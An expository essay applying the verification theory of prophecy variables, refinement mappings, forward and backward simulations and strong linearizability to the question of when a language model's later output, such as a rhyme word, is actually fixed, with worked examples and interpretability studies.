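# Prophecy-like variables in language models: choices that only later output fixes

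## What are prophecy variables, and why ask about them in language models?

In program verification, the branch of computer science concerned with proving that programs do what they should, a prophecy variable is an extra variable added to a program's description to help with a proof. Its value at any moment depends on what the program will do later, and adding it doesn't change the program's behaviour. Prophecy variables are needed when one description of a behaviour makes a choice early and the rest follows from it, while another description of the same behaviour makes that choice only later.

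People often explain the output of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by saying that the model made a choice early. When the second line of a couplet ends on a good rhyme, for example, an observer may say that the model picked the rhyme word first and then wrote toward it. Researchers at Anthropic have given this kind of account for their model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In such an account, "the rhyme word" is a high-level variable, meaning a quantity in a simple story about what the model does, which may or may not match anything inside the network. The theory of prophecy variables developed around concurrent programs, so applying it to language models is an analogy. The analogy is fairly close, because a language model producing text also moves from state to state in discrete steps.

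### Writing one token at a time

A language model reads and writes tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) gives the usual vocabulary size as 50,000 to 100,000 tokens. The prefix is all the tokens so far, both the user's prompt and the model's own output, including any hidden reasoning text that the system has kept. Once generation starts, the prompt is just the first part of the sequence and has no special status.

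Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are neural networks built from a stack of layers. The network turns each token in the prefix into a vector (a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Meta's Llama 3), and each layer in turn computes a new vector at every token position. These vectors are called hidden states. An operation called attention lets the hidden state at one position draw on other positions. For a given position, the layer computes a score for each position up to and including that one, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses the weights to sum the vectors at those positions. The hidden state at the tenth token can therefore depend on tokens one to ten but never on the eleventh, even when the eleventh is already in the text.

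From the final layer's hidden state at the last position, the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in the vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

Here $\tau$ is the temperature, a number that the user or developer chooses. Krishnamurthy works through a toy case in which the prefix is "The dog chased" and only three tokens are available: "cat" with a score of 2.0, "ball" with 1.0 and "car" with 0.1. At a temperature of 1 the probabilities come to about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. Halving the temperature sharpens the distribution and lifts "cat" to about 0.86; doubling it flattens the distribution and brings "cat" down to about 0.50. (Krishnamurthy prints 0.90 and 0.46 for these last two, which appear to be slips.)

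There are two common ways to choose a token from the probabilities. Sampling draws one at random in proportion to its probability, so "ball" would follow "The dog chased" about a quarter of the time. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Either way, the system appends the token to the prefix and repeats the procedure to choose the next one. This process is called autoregressive generation.

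The network scores only the next token. It could hardly score whole continuations, because a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about $9.5 \times 10^{93}$ different sequences of just twenty tokens (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026, *The Token Not Taken*). So the architecture has no dedicated place for "the word at the end of this line". If a model represents that word before writing it, training must have produced the representation somewhere in the hidden states.

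### What fixes the hidden states

Because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, its hidden states don't change when new tokens arrive. Serving systems can therefore store each position's key and value vectors in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them for every new token. *Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries* (2026) includes a lemma that, for a fixed model, the cache entry at each position is a deterministic function of the tokens up to that position. Any randomness in the cache therefore comes from randomness in the tokens.

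According to *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), two different prompts almost surely lead to different hidden states. The paper gives an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt one position at a time by trying candidate tokens and checking which one reproduces the observed state. So the hidden states preserve, at least in principle, all the information in the prefix. Everything in them comes from the prefix and the model's weights (the numbers set during training).

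In ordinary generation, chance enters only through the sampled token. Krishnamurthy describes generation as a process in which the cache is the state, the sampled token is the action, and the two together determine the next state. The draw happens outside the network, usually with a pseudo-random number generator. Hydari and Iqbal point out that the draw is also deterministic if the generator's internal state is fixed along with the weights, the prefix, the decoding settings and the numerical environment. With a fixed seed, then, the rhyme word is in a sense settled before the line begins, but it depends partly on a number that the network never receives as input, so no hidden state can reflect that number until a token has been sampled.

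In deployed systems, greedy decoding may not give the same text every time, though people often assume it does. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) traces the variation to rounding. Computers get slightly different results when they add fractional numbers in different orders, and the order depends on how many requests the hardware is processing together. A difference in the last digit can then swap two tokens whose scores are nearly equal. In one test in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the model Qwen3-8B gave the same greedy output for a fixed prompt alone and in batches of 32 and 128, but in a batch of 8 the output diverged at token 58. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared twelve combinations of hardware and batch size. It found that one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition varied with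 a standard deviation of up to 9% at low numerical precision, and hardly at all at higher precision. This variation makes "a function of the prefix" an idealisation, but it is noise for the question of early choices, because the rounding depends on the machine and its other traffic and gives a later word no way to influence an earlier state.

The same fact limits what a model can store without writing it as tokens. In *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) consider a chatbot asked to think of a five-digit number and score guesses at it. They argue that if the model "decides" on a number without writing it as tokens, the decision leaves no trace in the hardware. This is slightly too strong as worded, because a model whose weights lead it to 12345 every time it sees that request could represent 12345 in its hidden states. The prefix would already determine the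 number. But the hidden states cannot contain the result of a random choice among several numbers before a token records it. The rhyme case depends on the same distinction.

### States, steps and what it means to implement something

Verification theory has terms for comparing a detailed description of a system with a simpler one. Lamport and Merz (2020), in *Prophecy Made Simple*, introduce them with a clock that shows only the hour. A state is an assignment of values to variables, and the clock has one variable, the hour. A step is a pair of successive states, such as 3 followed by 4. A specification defines which sequences of states are acceptable. The clock must start at 12, and each change must add one to the hour, except that 1 follows 12.

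A clock that also shows minutes implements the hour clock, because anyone who covers up the minutes sees a sequence that the hour clock's specification allows. Only the minutes change in the 59 steps between one change of hour and the next, so a sensible specification has to allow steps in which nothing it mentions changes. More generally, one description implements another if every run of the first, viewed from outside, is also a permitted run of the second.

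Many specifications also use internal variables, which outsiders never see and are there only to explain how the visible ones change. The standard way to prove that a detailed system implements such a specification is to assign values to the internal variables for each state of the system. Sometimes the state doesn't hold enough information to determine those values, so the proof needs an auxiliary variable.

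A history variable supplies information about the past. Suppose a device accepts whole numbers one at a time and displays the average so far after each one. One description of the device keeps the full list of inputs, while another keeps only their count and sum. Both produce the same displays, but the list can't be reconstructed from the second description's state, because a count of 2 and a sum of 1 could have come from 3 and −2 or from 0 and 1. Adding a history variable that records each input as it arrives solves this, and the variable only has to store inputs the device has already received.

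A prophecy variable supplies information about the future. In an example from Lamport's *A Science of Concurrent Programs* (2025), an artist submits pictures to a censor, who either displays or rejects each one. One program makes the decision when the picture arrives, and the other makes it only when the picture is due to be displayed or rejected. An outside observer can't tell the programs apart. Yet proving that the late-deciding program implements the early-deciding one requires a value for "the decision" just after the picture arrives, when nothing in the late program's state determines it. Lamport's solution is to add a variable that guesses yes or no on arrival, and to forbid the later step from contradicting the guess. Every run of the original program is still possible, as a run in which the guess was right. A wrong guess at worst produces a run that stops early, which the specification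 allows. The variable is part of the proof and gives the censor no foresight. Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport introduced the idea in a paper showing that, under certain conditions, history and prophecy variables together make a state-by-state mapping possible. *Linearizability! Refinement! Prophecy!*, a post on the blog Surfing Complexity, traces their motivation to a queue algorithm in which the order of the items could depend on future events.

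### Reading a hidden state and showing that the model uses it

Whether a language model resembles the early censor or the late one depends partly on its hidden states, which researchers examine with three main tools. One is probing, which means training a small separate model, the probe, to predict some quantity from the hidden states, such as the word that will end the line. If the probe does well on text it wasn't trained on, the hidden states carry information about that quantity.

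Steering means adding a vector to a model's hidden state as it generates text, to push the output in a chosen direction. A researcher might add a vector associated with "green" at the end of the first line and see whether the second line now ends in "green".

In activation patching, a researcher takes all or part of a hidden state from the model's run on one prompt, substitutes it for the corresponding state in a run on another prompt, and sees what changes. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for such methods, pairs each base prompt with a counterfactual one and tests whether swapping the part of the network that supposedly holds a variable has the same effect as changing that variable in the simple account. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) applies the same standard, under which a high-level account holds of a language model if matching interventions on the account and the model give the same output.

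Probing can show that a hidden state contains information, but not that the model uses it. A hidden state at the end of a line ending in "grab it" will carry information about the likely rhyme "rabbit" simply because it carries information about "grab it". Since the hidden states in principle preserve the entire prefix, a powerful enough probe could work out the likely rhyme itself, from information the model never used for that purpose. Steering and patching give better evidence of use, because the researcher changes the representation and the later text changes with it. However, a large enough change can put the network into states it would never reach on its own.

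Evidence that a model uses a representation still doesn't show when the choice became fixed. A representation of "rabbit" at the line break could raise the chance of that ending from 5% to 60%. A patching experiment would correctly identify it as a cause, but 40% of lines would still end in another word. The finished text doesn't show when the choice became fixed either. Kocakir and Ugurdag compare two hosts of a number-guessing game, one that draws its secret number at the start and one that draws no number and samples each answer from those still compatible with its earlier ones. The two hosts produce exactly the same distribution of games, and in simulation the games lasted 5.92 guesses on average with either host.

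When we say that a model "picked a rhyme word, then wrote toward it", we can ask whether the prefix had already fixed the word at that moment or whether only the words that followed fixed it. Under sampling, either is possible. Under greedy decoding, the question is almost trivial because the prefix determines every later word (rounding aside), whether or not the model represents any of them in advance.

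## When does a step-by-step mapping need to know the future?

Write $V(S)$ for the visible runs of a description $S$, meaning its runs without the internal variables, where steps that change nothing visible don't count. In this notation, a detailed system $S_1$ implements a simpler description $S_2$ exactly when

$$V(S_1) \subseteq V(S_2).$$

To check this directly, one would have to take every possible run of $S_1$ and find values for the internal variables of $S_2$ that turn it into a run of $S_2$. The right value at one moment may depend on the whole run, including the part still to come. A refinement mapping avoids this by computing the values from the current state alone. Abadi and Lamport (1988), in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, define it as a function $f$ from the states of $S_1$ to the states of $S_2$ with these properties:

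- $f$ leaves the visible part of every state as it is.
- $f$ takes every initial state of $S_1$ to an initial state of $S_2$.
- If $S_1$ can step from $s$ to $t$, then either $S_2$ can step from $f(s)$ to $f(t)$, or $f(s) = f(t)$.
- $f$ takes every run of $S_1$ to a run that meets any further requirement of $S_2$ on whole runs, for example that the system never halts.

Only the last property concerns whole runs. The others involve single states and pairs of states, which is what makes the method practical.

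A refinement mapping proves that a system implements a description, but a system can implement a description even when no mapping exists. The description may keep information that the system has discarded, such as the full list of inputs to the averaging device, in which case a history variable can supply it. The description may also take more steps than the system does. Or it may make a choice earlier than it has to, like the early-deciding censor in the previous section. Abadi and Lamport illustrate this last case with two programs that each display ten arbitrary values in sequence. One program picks all ten before it displays any, and the other picks each value as it displays it. Mapping the early program to the late one is easy, since the mapping can ignore the stored values, but there is no mapping in the other direction.

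### An average with an undo button

Lamport and Merz work through a small case in full. It starts from the version of the averaging device that keeps only a count and a sum. The variable $in$ holds either a number that the device has just received or the special value $rdy$, for "ready"; $out$ is the display; $num$ and $sum$ are the count and the sum. At the start $in = rdy$ and everything else is 0. A prime marks the value after a step, and there are two kinds of step:

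- **Input:** if $in = rdy$, then $in'$ is any whole number and nothing else changes.
- **Output:** if $in \neq rdy$, then $sum' = sum + in$, $num' = num + 1$, $out' = sum'/num'$ and $in' = rdy$.

Now let only the display be visible, and consider a variant with one more kind of step:

- **Undo:** if $in \neq rdy$, then $in' = rdy$ and nothing else changes.

The variant can throw away a number it has received but not yet averaged. An observer who sees only the display can't notice this, so the variant implements the original device. The matching run of the original leaves out every input that the variant later throws away.

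Yet no refinement mapping exists. Let $\overline{in}$ be the value a mapping would give to the original's $in$. Suppose the variant has just started and takes in 3. It may now display 3. That single step changes $out$, so it must match an Output step of the original, which can display 3 at this point only if it already holds 3. The mapping must therefore set $\overline{in} = 3$. But from the same state the variant may instead undo the 3, take in 5 and display 5. The original can remove a number only by averaging it into the display, so it would still hold the 3. A history variable doesn't help, because the two continuations have the same past.

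Lamport and Merz add a variable $p$ whose value is either *do* or *undo*. It predicts whether the next step other than an Input will be an Output or an Undo. Lamport and Merz define the extended steps as follows:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Input}^p &: \ \text{Input and } p' = p\\
\text{Output}^p &: \ p = do,\ \text{Output, and } p' \in \{do, undo\}\\
\text{Undo}^p &: \ p = undo,\ \text{Undo, and } p' \in \{do, undo\}
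\end{aligned}$$

At the start $p$ may have either value. The mapping is now

$$\overline{in} = \begin{cases} rdy & \text{if } p = undo\\ in & \text{if } p = do \end{cases} \qquad \overline{num} = num, \qquad \overline{sum} = sum.$$

In other words, the original device never receives a number that the variant is going to undo. Here is a run in which the variant averages 3 and −2 but undoes a 7 in between:

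| Step of the variant | $in$ | $p$ | $out$ | $\overline{in}$ | Matching step of the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | rdy | do | 0 | rdy | (start) |
| Input 3 | 3 | do | 0 | 3 | Input 3 |
| Output | rdy | undo | 3 | rdy | Output |
| Input 7 | 7 | undo | 3 | rdy | none |
| Undo | rdy | do | 3 | rdy | none |
| Input −2 | −2 | do | 3 | −2 | Input −2 |
| Output | rdy | do | 1/2 | rdy | Output |

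This proves something about the variant only if adding $p$ doesn't change what the variant can do. Adding $p$ allows no new behaviour, because each extended step is an old step with an extra condition, and deleting $p$ from a run of the extended system leaves a run of the variant. It also removes no behaviour, because we can take any run of the variant and set $p$ at each point to the prediction that turns out to be right, and the result obeys all the rules above.

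As with the censor, a wrong prediction at worst makes a run stop early, even if the prediction could never come true. Lamport and Merz show this with a counter that adds one at each step and a $p$ that may predict an impossible step. Requiring the counter to keep going rules out the runs with impossible predictions and no others.

The same method works for predictions with more structure. If the device keeps a queue of waiting inputs, $p$ can be a list with one prediction per input. If the inputs are 3, 2, 1, 4, 7 and the predictions are *do, undo, undo, do, undo*, the mapping gives the original device a queue containing only 3 and 4.

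### When is a mapping guaranteed to exist?

Lamport recalls that, before he and Abadi wrote their paper, his colleague Jim Saxe had found a simple example that history variables couldn't handle and had devised a more complicated mapping rule for it. Lamport saw that an ordinary mapping would work if one added a variable that predicts the future, called a prophecy variable, and he guessed that history and prophecy variables would always be enough. Abadi and Lamport proved that if $S_1$ implements $S_2$, one can add a history variable and a prophecy variable to $S_1$ so that a refinement mapping to $S_2$ exists, provided that $S_1$ is machine closed and $S_2$ has finite invisible nondeterminism and is internally continuous.

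$S_1$ is machine-closed if its requirements on whole runs never forbid a finite stretch of behaviour that its rules for single steps allow. This matters because a refinement mapping has to match every step that the step rules permit, including steps that the whole-run requirements later exclude. If the step rules permitted anything and a whole-run requirement imposed all the restrictions, the mapping would have to match every possible step. Auxiliary variables wouldn't help, because they attach to the step rules.

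Finite invisible nondeterminism means that for any finite stretch of visible behaviour, $S_2$ has only finitely many possible hidden histories. Abadi and Lamport explain the need for it with a counter that goes up from 0 and may stop at any point, but never passes 9. A prophecy variable can hold an upper limit on the number of remaining steps, and every run has a suitable first value. If the counter has no ceiling, the first value can be any whole number, but a run that goes on forever will exceed whichever limit is chosen. Adding the variable would therefore remove that run, which it must never do. To prevent this, the 1988 definition allows only finitely many predictions in each state, which limits the hidden choices they can account for.

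Internal continuity rules out hidden variables whose value depends on the infinite future. If an internally continuous description forbids a run, the run's visible part and some finite portion of the whole run are enough to show that it is forbidden. Suppose instead that $S_2$ is a counter with a hidden flag, fixed at the start, that is *true* in runs that eventually stop and *false* in runs that never do. For an endless run the flag must be *false*, but no finite part of the run shows that *true* would be wrong. Abadi and Lamport prove that no prophecy variable of their kind can produce a correct mapping in this case.

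The newer prophecy variables of Lamport and Merz don't need these conditions. In their proof, one variable records every state so far and another predicts all the states still to come, so together they make up a complete run. Since $S_1$ implements $S_2$, some run of $S_2$ matches it, and the mapping looks up the current position in that run. Lamport and Merz don't recommend this method for writing proofs, because it would "place a state-based veneer over a behavioral proof".

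This result means that a mapping with unrestricted prophecy exists whenever the visible behaviour fits, so finding one provides no further evidence about how the system works inside. For example, an account might say that a language model picks a rhyme word at the start of the line. If the account permits every text the model can produce, some prophecy variable will make the account match the model step by step, whatever the hidden states contain. A mapping that uses only the state and its past would be more informative.

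### Simulating forwards and backwards

Lynch and Vaandrager's *Forward and Backward Simulations* (1995) expresses the same distinction using relations. A refinement mapping assigns exactly one high-level state to each low-level state, whereas a simulation may relate a low-level state to several high-level ones. For simulations, there are two ways to check that the low-level and high-level steps correspond.

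A forward simulation relates each initial state of the system to at least one initial state of the description. Whenever the system steps from $s$ to $t$, for each state $u$ related to $s$, the description must be able to get from $u$ to some state related to $t$ with the same visible effect. In a backward simulation, the check starts from the end of the step. Every state of the system must have at least one related state, and every state related to an initial state must itself be initial. Whenever the system steps from $s$ to $t$, for each state $v$ related to $t$, the description must be able to reach $v$ from some state related to $s$ with the same visible effect.

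Suppose two programs each print "the" and then either "cat" or "dog". The early-choice program chooses the animal as it prints "the", which leaves it in state CAT or DOG. The late-choice program has a single state, MIDDLE, after "the". In a forward simulation from the late program to the early one, every state related to MIDDLE must be able to match both continuations. CAT can't match "dog" and DOG can't match "cat", so relating MIDDLE to either state, or to both, fails. A backward simulation can relate MIDDLE to both states because each step back starts after the animal is printed, and leads to DOG if the late program printed "dog" and to CAT if it printed "cat".

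Lynch and Vaandrager show that a forward simulation amounts to a history variable plus a refinement mapping, and a backward simulation to a prophecy variable plus a refinement mapping. They also show that the two together are enough. If a description permits all the finite visible runs of a system, there is always some intermediate system with a forward simulation leading to it and a backward simulation leading on to the description. The intermediate system can be very plain, with nothing in its state except the visible history so far. (For infinite runs, the backward simulation must also relate each state to only finitely many others, or the description must have finite invisible nondeterminism, much as in Abadi and Lamport's theorem.)

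They also show that a forward simulation, which needs no prophecy, always suffices if the high-level description is deterministic, meaning that the visible run so far fixes its internal state. So a proof needs to look ahead only if the visible run so far leaves some of that internal state undetermined.

### A queue whose order depends on later events

Descriptions of this sort are common in concurrent programming, where several processes use the same data at once. The usual standard of correctness there is linearizability, which requires every operation to appear to take effect at a single instant between its call and its return. The high-level description of a queue has an internal list. Each enqueue adds its item to the back at some instant, and each dequeue removes the front item.

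Maurice Herlihy and Jeannette Wing, who defined linearizability, gave a queue algorithm that meets this standard but has no refinement mapping without prophecy. The algorithm keeps items in an array. An enqueue reserves the next free slot, then writes its item there in a separate step. A dequeue searches the reserved slots in order and takes the first item it finds.

Suppose one process reserves slot 1 for an item X and then pauses, while another reserves slot 2, writes Y and returns. Because Y's enqueue has returned, Y must already be in the internal list. If the first process then resumes and writes X, the next dequeue will find X first, so X must have joined the list before Y. But if a dequeue searches while slot 1 is still empty, it will skip that slot and take Y, so Y must be at the front. The array is in the same state in both cases when Y's enqueue returns, so no function of that state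 can give the right list for both.

Lamport and Merz find the same pattern in a snapshot algorithm, which reads several registers as if at one instant. The reader goes through the registers repeatedly until two successive passes agree. Suppose two registers both hold *old*. The reader completes one pass, begins a second, and finds *old* in register 1. A writer then changes register 1 to *new* and finishes. If the reader now finds *old* in register 2, its passes agree and it returns *old, old*, so the snapshot must have happened before the write. If a second writer changes register 2 first, the passes disagree and the reader continues until it returns *new, new*, so the snapshot must have happened after the first write. The high-level description needs an order for the snapshot and the first write when the first writer finishes, but that order depends on whether the second writer later changes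 register 2 before the reader reaches it.

### Waiting instead of predicting

Sometimes a mapping can avoid prediction by making the high-level step happen later. A stuttering variable does this by adding steps during which none of the system's own variables change. For example, the hour clock from the previous section also implements the clock with minutes, once the minutes are hidden. The mapping needs 59 idle steps between changes of the hour so that the hidden minutes can advance.

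Lamport and Merz point out that this also solves the undo example without prediction. The original device receives its number during an idle step added just before each Output. By then the variant is about to display the new average, so the original never receives a number that the variant undoes.

The trick works because the display is the only visible variable, so nobody can see when the original receives its input. Waiting isn't possible in the queue, because the return of Y's enqueue is visible. Y has to be in the list by that moment, with X either ahead of it or not, even though the array leaves that open. Lamport and Merz consider their undo examples unrealistically simple for this reason, and see no reason to think that stuttering variables could replace prophecy variables in realistic cases.

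An account can place a choice as late as the first visible output that depends on it. For example, an account of a couplet could place the choice of rhyme at the rhyming word itself, unless earlier words in the line already depend on it.

### What a mapping with prophecy doesn't preserve

A refinement mapping, with or without prophecy, guarantees that the description allows every visible run of the system. So if every run the description allows meets a requirement, every visible run of the system meets it too. This may not hold for requirements on the set of runs as a whole, which computer scientists call hyperproperties. Examples are requirements on the probability of an outcome and the requirement that no information leaks.

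Golab, Higham and Woelfel (2011), in *Linearizable Implementations Do Not Suffice for Randomized Distributed Computation*, show this with a single register that starts at 1. One process writes 2 to the register, flips a fair coin that gives 0 or 2, and writes the result. Another process reads the register once. A scheduler decides when each process moves and tries to make the value read as low as possible. If each read and write is a single indivisible step, the lowest average the scheduler can achieve is 1, since reading at the beginning gives 1 and reading at the end gives 0 or 2 with equal probability.

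A linearizable implementation can replace the register with three bits, numbered 0, 1 and 2. The value is the number of the lowest bit that is on. To write a value, a process switches on the bit with that number and then switches off all the lower ones. To read, a process scans upwards until it finds a bit that is on, then scans back down to check whether a lower bit has come on since. The scheduler lets the reader scan up to bit 1, which is on, and pauses it there. It then lets the writer run all its steps, including the coin flip, before the reader scans back down. If the coin gave 0, bit 0 is now on and the reader returns 0. If the coin gave 2, bit 0 is off and the reader returns 1. The average returned value is 1/2.

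Each of these runs is legitimate on its own. The read takes effect before both writes if it returns 1 and after both if it returns 0. But its position depends on a coin flipped after the read began. With an indivisible register, a scheduler could get an average of 1/2 only by knowing the coin's result in advance. A prophecy variable provides that result in advance, so a run-by-run proof succeeds without revealing the change in probabilities. The scheduler in this example fixes the whole schedule beforehand, so it doesn't react to the coin. According to *Blunting an Adversary Against Randomized Concurrent Programs with Linearizable Implementations* (2021), effects of this kind can greatly raise the chance of a bad outcome, such as a program that never finishes.

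Making a choice late doesn't always change the probabilities. In the number-guessing game from the previous section, the early and late hosts produced the same distribution because the late host's answers depended only on its earlier answers and its own fresh draws. The register's answer, by contrast, depends on what another process does while the read is still open. An experimenter who alters a model's hidden state partway through a text also acts while a choice is still open. The same problem may therefore arise for causal abstraction, which requires that matching interventions on a simple account and on the network have the same effect.

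*Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (Attiya and Enea, 2019) gives an example with a secret bit in place of a coin. Several processes share a stack. Two of them each push a number, 0 and 1, and then pop one; a third pushes 2 and then reads the secret. If the stack's operations are indivisible, no schedule can guarantee that a given process pops the secret value. Either both pops happen before the third process pushes 2, and so before it reads the secret, or one pop returns 2 and the other returns 1, which can't match a secret of 0. But in one well-known linearizable stack, a pop first checks how far the array is filled and only later looks for an item. The scheduler can pause both pops between these two steps, with 0 and 1 in the array, and wait for the secret. Whichever pop then goes first will get the 1, so the scheduler can choose the order that makes the given process's result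 equal the secret every time.

To exclude such effects, Golab and colleagues proposed a stricter standard, strong linearizability. Ordinary linearizability requires only that each complete run have some valid order of operations. Strong linearizability requires a rule $f$ that assigns every partial run a valid order that can only be extended as the run continues. If the partial run $G$ is the beginning of $H$, then $f(G)$ is the beginning of $f(H)$. The order of all operations placed before a coin flip is therefore fixed by the time the coin lands. They prove that a scheduler that sees each coin flip as it happens, but not before, can do no more with strongly linearizable objects than with indivisible ones. Conversely, if the scheduler gains nothing, the runs must be strongly linearizable.

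Attiya and Enea then defined a stronger form of implementation that preserves hyperproperties, and proved that it holds exactly when a forward simulation exists. Strong linearizability is the special case in which the description's operations are indivisible. When a proof needs prophecy because the system matches its description only through a backward simulation, the description may be wrong about probabilities and information leaks, even though it is right about every single run. Objects that do not meet the stronger definition include the Herlihy–Wing queue and the usual snapshot algorithms.

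That test can't always be met. Welch (2022), in *Using Linearizable Objects in Randomized Concurrent Programs*, reports that no strongly linearizable snapshot or multi-writer register exists when processes communicate by sending messages, although many ordinary implementations can be modified to come close to the right probabilities. The other option is to change the description. For snapshots, Attiya and Enea suggest a description in which the reader collects several snapshots during its operation and returns any one of them. Lamport and Merz arrive at nearly the same description while working on proofs. Theirs keeps a list of every state of the memory since the read began and picks one only when the read ends, so the algorithm can be mapped to it using only a history variable. For the queue, they replace the ordered list with a partially ordered set, which records only the ordering constraints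 that already hold. In their view, if a mapping needs auxiliary variables, the high-level description contains information that an implementation doesn't need to keep.

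## What would make a variable in a language model prophecy-like?

Let $V$ be anything a reader can work out from a finished text, such as the word that ends a line or the option a model picked in a multiple-choice question. While the text is still unfinished, the model's probabilities for successive tokens also give $V$ a probability distribution, which changes as the prefix grows. Entropy measures how spread out that distribution is. If $x_{\le t}$ is the prefix up to token $t$, then

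$$H(V \mid x_{\le t}) = -\sum_v P(v \mid x_{\le t})\,\log_2 P(v \mid x_{\le t}).$$

The entropy is 0 bits when one value has all the probability, and 1 bit when there are two equally likely values. $V$ is settled at $t$ if the entropy is zero, meaning that every continuation the model could sample gives the same value, and open otherwise. A settled variable stays settled, because a longer prefix only rules out continuations.

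If $V$ is open at $t$, no function of the hidden states up to $t$ can equal $V$ in every run, however large the network or complex the probe. The prefix has at least two possible continuations that give $V$ different values. The hidden states up to $t$ are identical in both runs, so any function of them gives the same output in both and is wrong in at least one. The most accurate function outputs the most probable value given the prefix, and it is right with probability $\max_v P(v \mid x_{\le t})$.

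Suppose we say that the model chooses "night" at $t$ in the runs that end in "night", and "light" at the same $t$ in the runs that end in "light". If both endings are still possible at $t$, this account relies on information from later tokens, as the early-deciding censor's "decision" did. So a variable is prophecy-like at $t$ if an account assigns its final value at $t$ while other values are still possible. This depends on the account as well as the model. If we instead say that the model leans 70 to 30 toward "night" at $t$, the account doesn't rely on later tokens, because the prefix determines the leaning.

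Under a strict reading of the definition, almost every choice stays open until the relevant word appears, because the softmax gives every token at least a small probability. Some decoding methods set the probability of unlikely tokens to exactly zero. Otherwise, a researcher has to decide how close to 0 or 1 a probability must be for the choice to count as fixed. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) counts a model's decision to refuse a request as "locked" when at most 5% or at least 95% of sampled responses are refusals.

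### Determined, represented and used

"The model has already chosen the rhyme" could mean that the prefix determines the word ($V$ is settled), that the hidden states represent the word so that a simple probe can read it, or that the model uses this representation, so that changing it changes the later text to match. A commitment needs all three, and each can occur without the others.

Under greedy decoding, restarting a half-finished run from the same prefix will produce the same ending. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Does a Language Model Commit?* that this agreement is a tautology and not evidence of early commitment. The first line of a greedily decoded story determines its five-hundredth word, but there is no reason to expect the network to represent that word yet.

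To get around this, Zhang and colleagues looked at the model's probabilities as well as its greedy output. They asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct questions such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, and required a five-line response ending in a verdict. At each token before the verdict they computed

$$\delta = \log P(\text{yes} \mid x_{\le t}) - \log P(\text{no} \mid x_{\le t}),$$

where "yes" and "no" stand for complete wordings of the verdict, scored as if they came next. They dated commitment to the first token from which $\delta$ favoured the eventual answer without ever switching sides again, and at which one answer had at least 88% of the probability the two shared. Averaged within each version of the task, this came 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict was readable.

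In the basic version the model got all 96 questions right, so the prompt determined the answer from the start. This would probably also be true under sampling, at least most of the time. Yet $\delta$ stabilised only around token 26 of the response, and the verdict appeared around token 43. If made to answer before $\delta$ stabilised, the model would not have given the answer steadily and confidently, presumably because it hadn't finished the sum.

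A linear readout of one layer's hidden state tracked $\delta$ closely, with a correlation of 0.955 in the basic version. When Zhang and colleagues steered the hidden states, $\delta$ shifted, but the generated answer didn't reliably change. So the hidden states represented the preference, but the experiment did not establish that the model used that representation to produce its answer.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, found a similar gap in gpt-oss-20b as it navigated a small grid with walls, a key and a locked door. Before the model began reasoning, probes could read from its hidden states whether it held the key and whether the door was open, with 100% accuracy on held-out states. The model still made many poor moves. In three cases the paper describes, it walked into a wall even though it correctly answered, when asked separately,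 that the way was blocked. Editing its hidden states during reasoning gave only limited control over the move, but replacing the written reasoning with reasoning from a different decision made the move follow the new text.

A model can also represent values that $V$ never takes. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) reports that hidden states keep information about correct continuations that the model doesn't go on to write. If both "night" and "light" can be read from the hidden states at the start of a line, the rhyme may well be undecided.

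### One line written by two programs

Suppose a line of verse will end in "night" or "light", and only one other word in it varies, an adjective that is either "dark" or "bright". The invented probabilities of the four possible lines are:

| | ends in "night" | ends in "light" | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dark" | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.59 |
| "bright" | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| total | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1 |

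An early-choice program draws the rhyme first, with probability 0.7 for "night" and 0.3 for "light". It then writes "dark" with probability 0.8 if it drew "night" and 0.1 if it drew "light", and otherwise writes "bright". A late-choice program draws the adjective first, with probability 0.59 for "dark". After "dark", it ends the line in "night" with probability 0.56/0.59, or about 0.95; after "bright", it does so with probability 0.14/0.41, or about 0.34. Multiplying the probabilities shows that both programs produce each pair of words with the same probability.

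Nobody could distinguish the two programs from their finished lines alone, however many there were, but the programs would respond differently if someone forced the adjective. A language model always samples in the late program's order, because its first random draw picks the first word.

Before the line starts, the entropy of the rhyme is 0.88 bits. After "dark" it falls to 0.29 bits. After "bright" it rises slightly, to 0.93 bits, because the odds are closer to even. A particular word can make a later word less predictable, but averaged over the possible words, entropy can't rise. Here the average after the adjective is $0.59 \times 0.29 + 0.41 \times 0.93 \approx 0.55$ bits, so the adjective gives about 0.33 bits of information about the rhyme, which stays open until the model writes it.

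Suppose we add a prophecy variable to the late program, as Lamport did for the censor. The variable guesses "night" with probability 0.7, and a wrong guess stops the run. The guess and the line are both "night" in 49% of runs and both "light" in 9%, so "night" makes up 84% of the runs that finish, when it should make up 70%. Guessing each word with probability 0.5 would keep the right proportions but stop half the runs.

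Lamport's method doesn't depend on how often runs occur, so none of this affects his proofs. To keep the probabilities right without losing any runs, the guess has to affect the later draws, which makes the program the same as the early-choice program. For example, after a guess of "night", the adjective must be "dark" with probability 0.8.

### Putting off a draw

Probability theorists call the general rule the principle of deferred decisions. It allows a program to postpone a random draw until something visible depends on it, as long as the program then draws from the distribution that fits everything visible so far. For a hidden choice $V$, the late program gets its next-token probabilities by averaging over the values still possible:

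$$P(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t}) = \sum_v P(v \mid x_{\le t})\,P(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t}, v).$$

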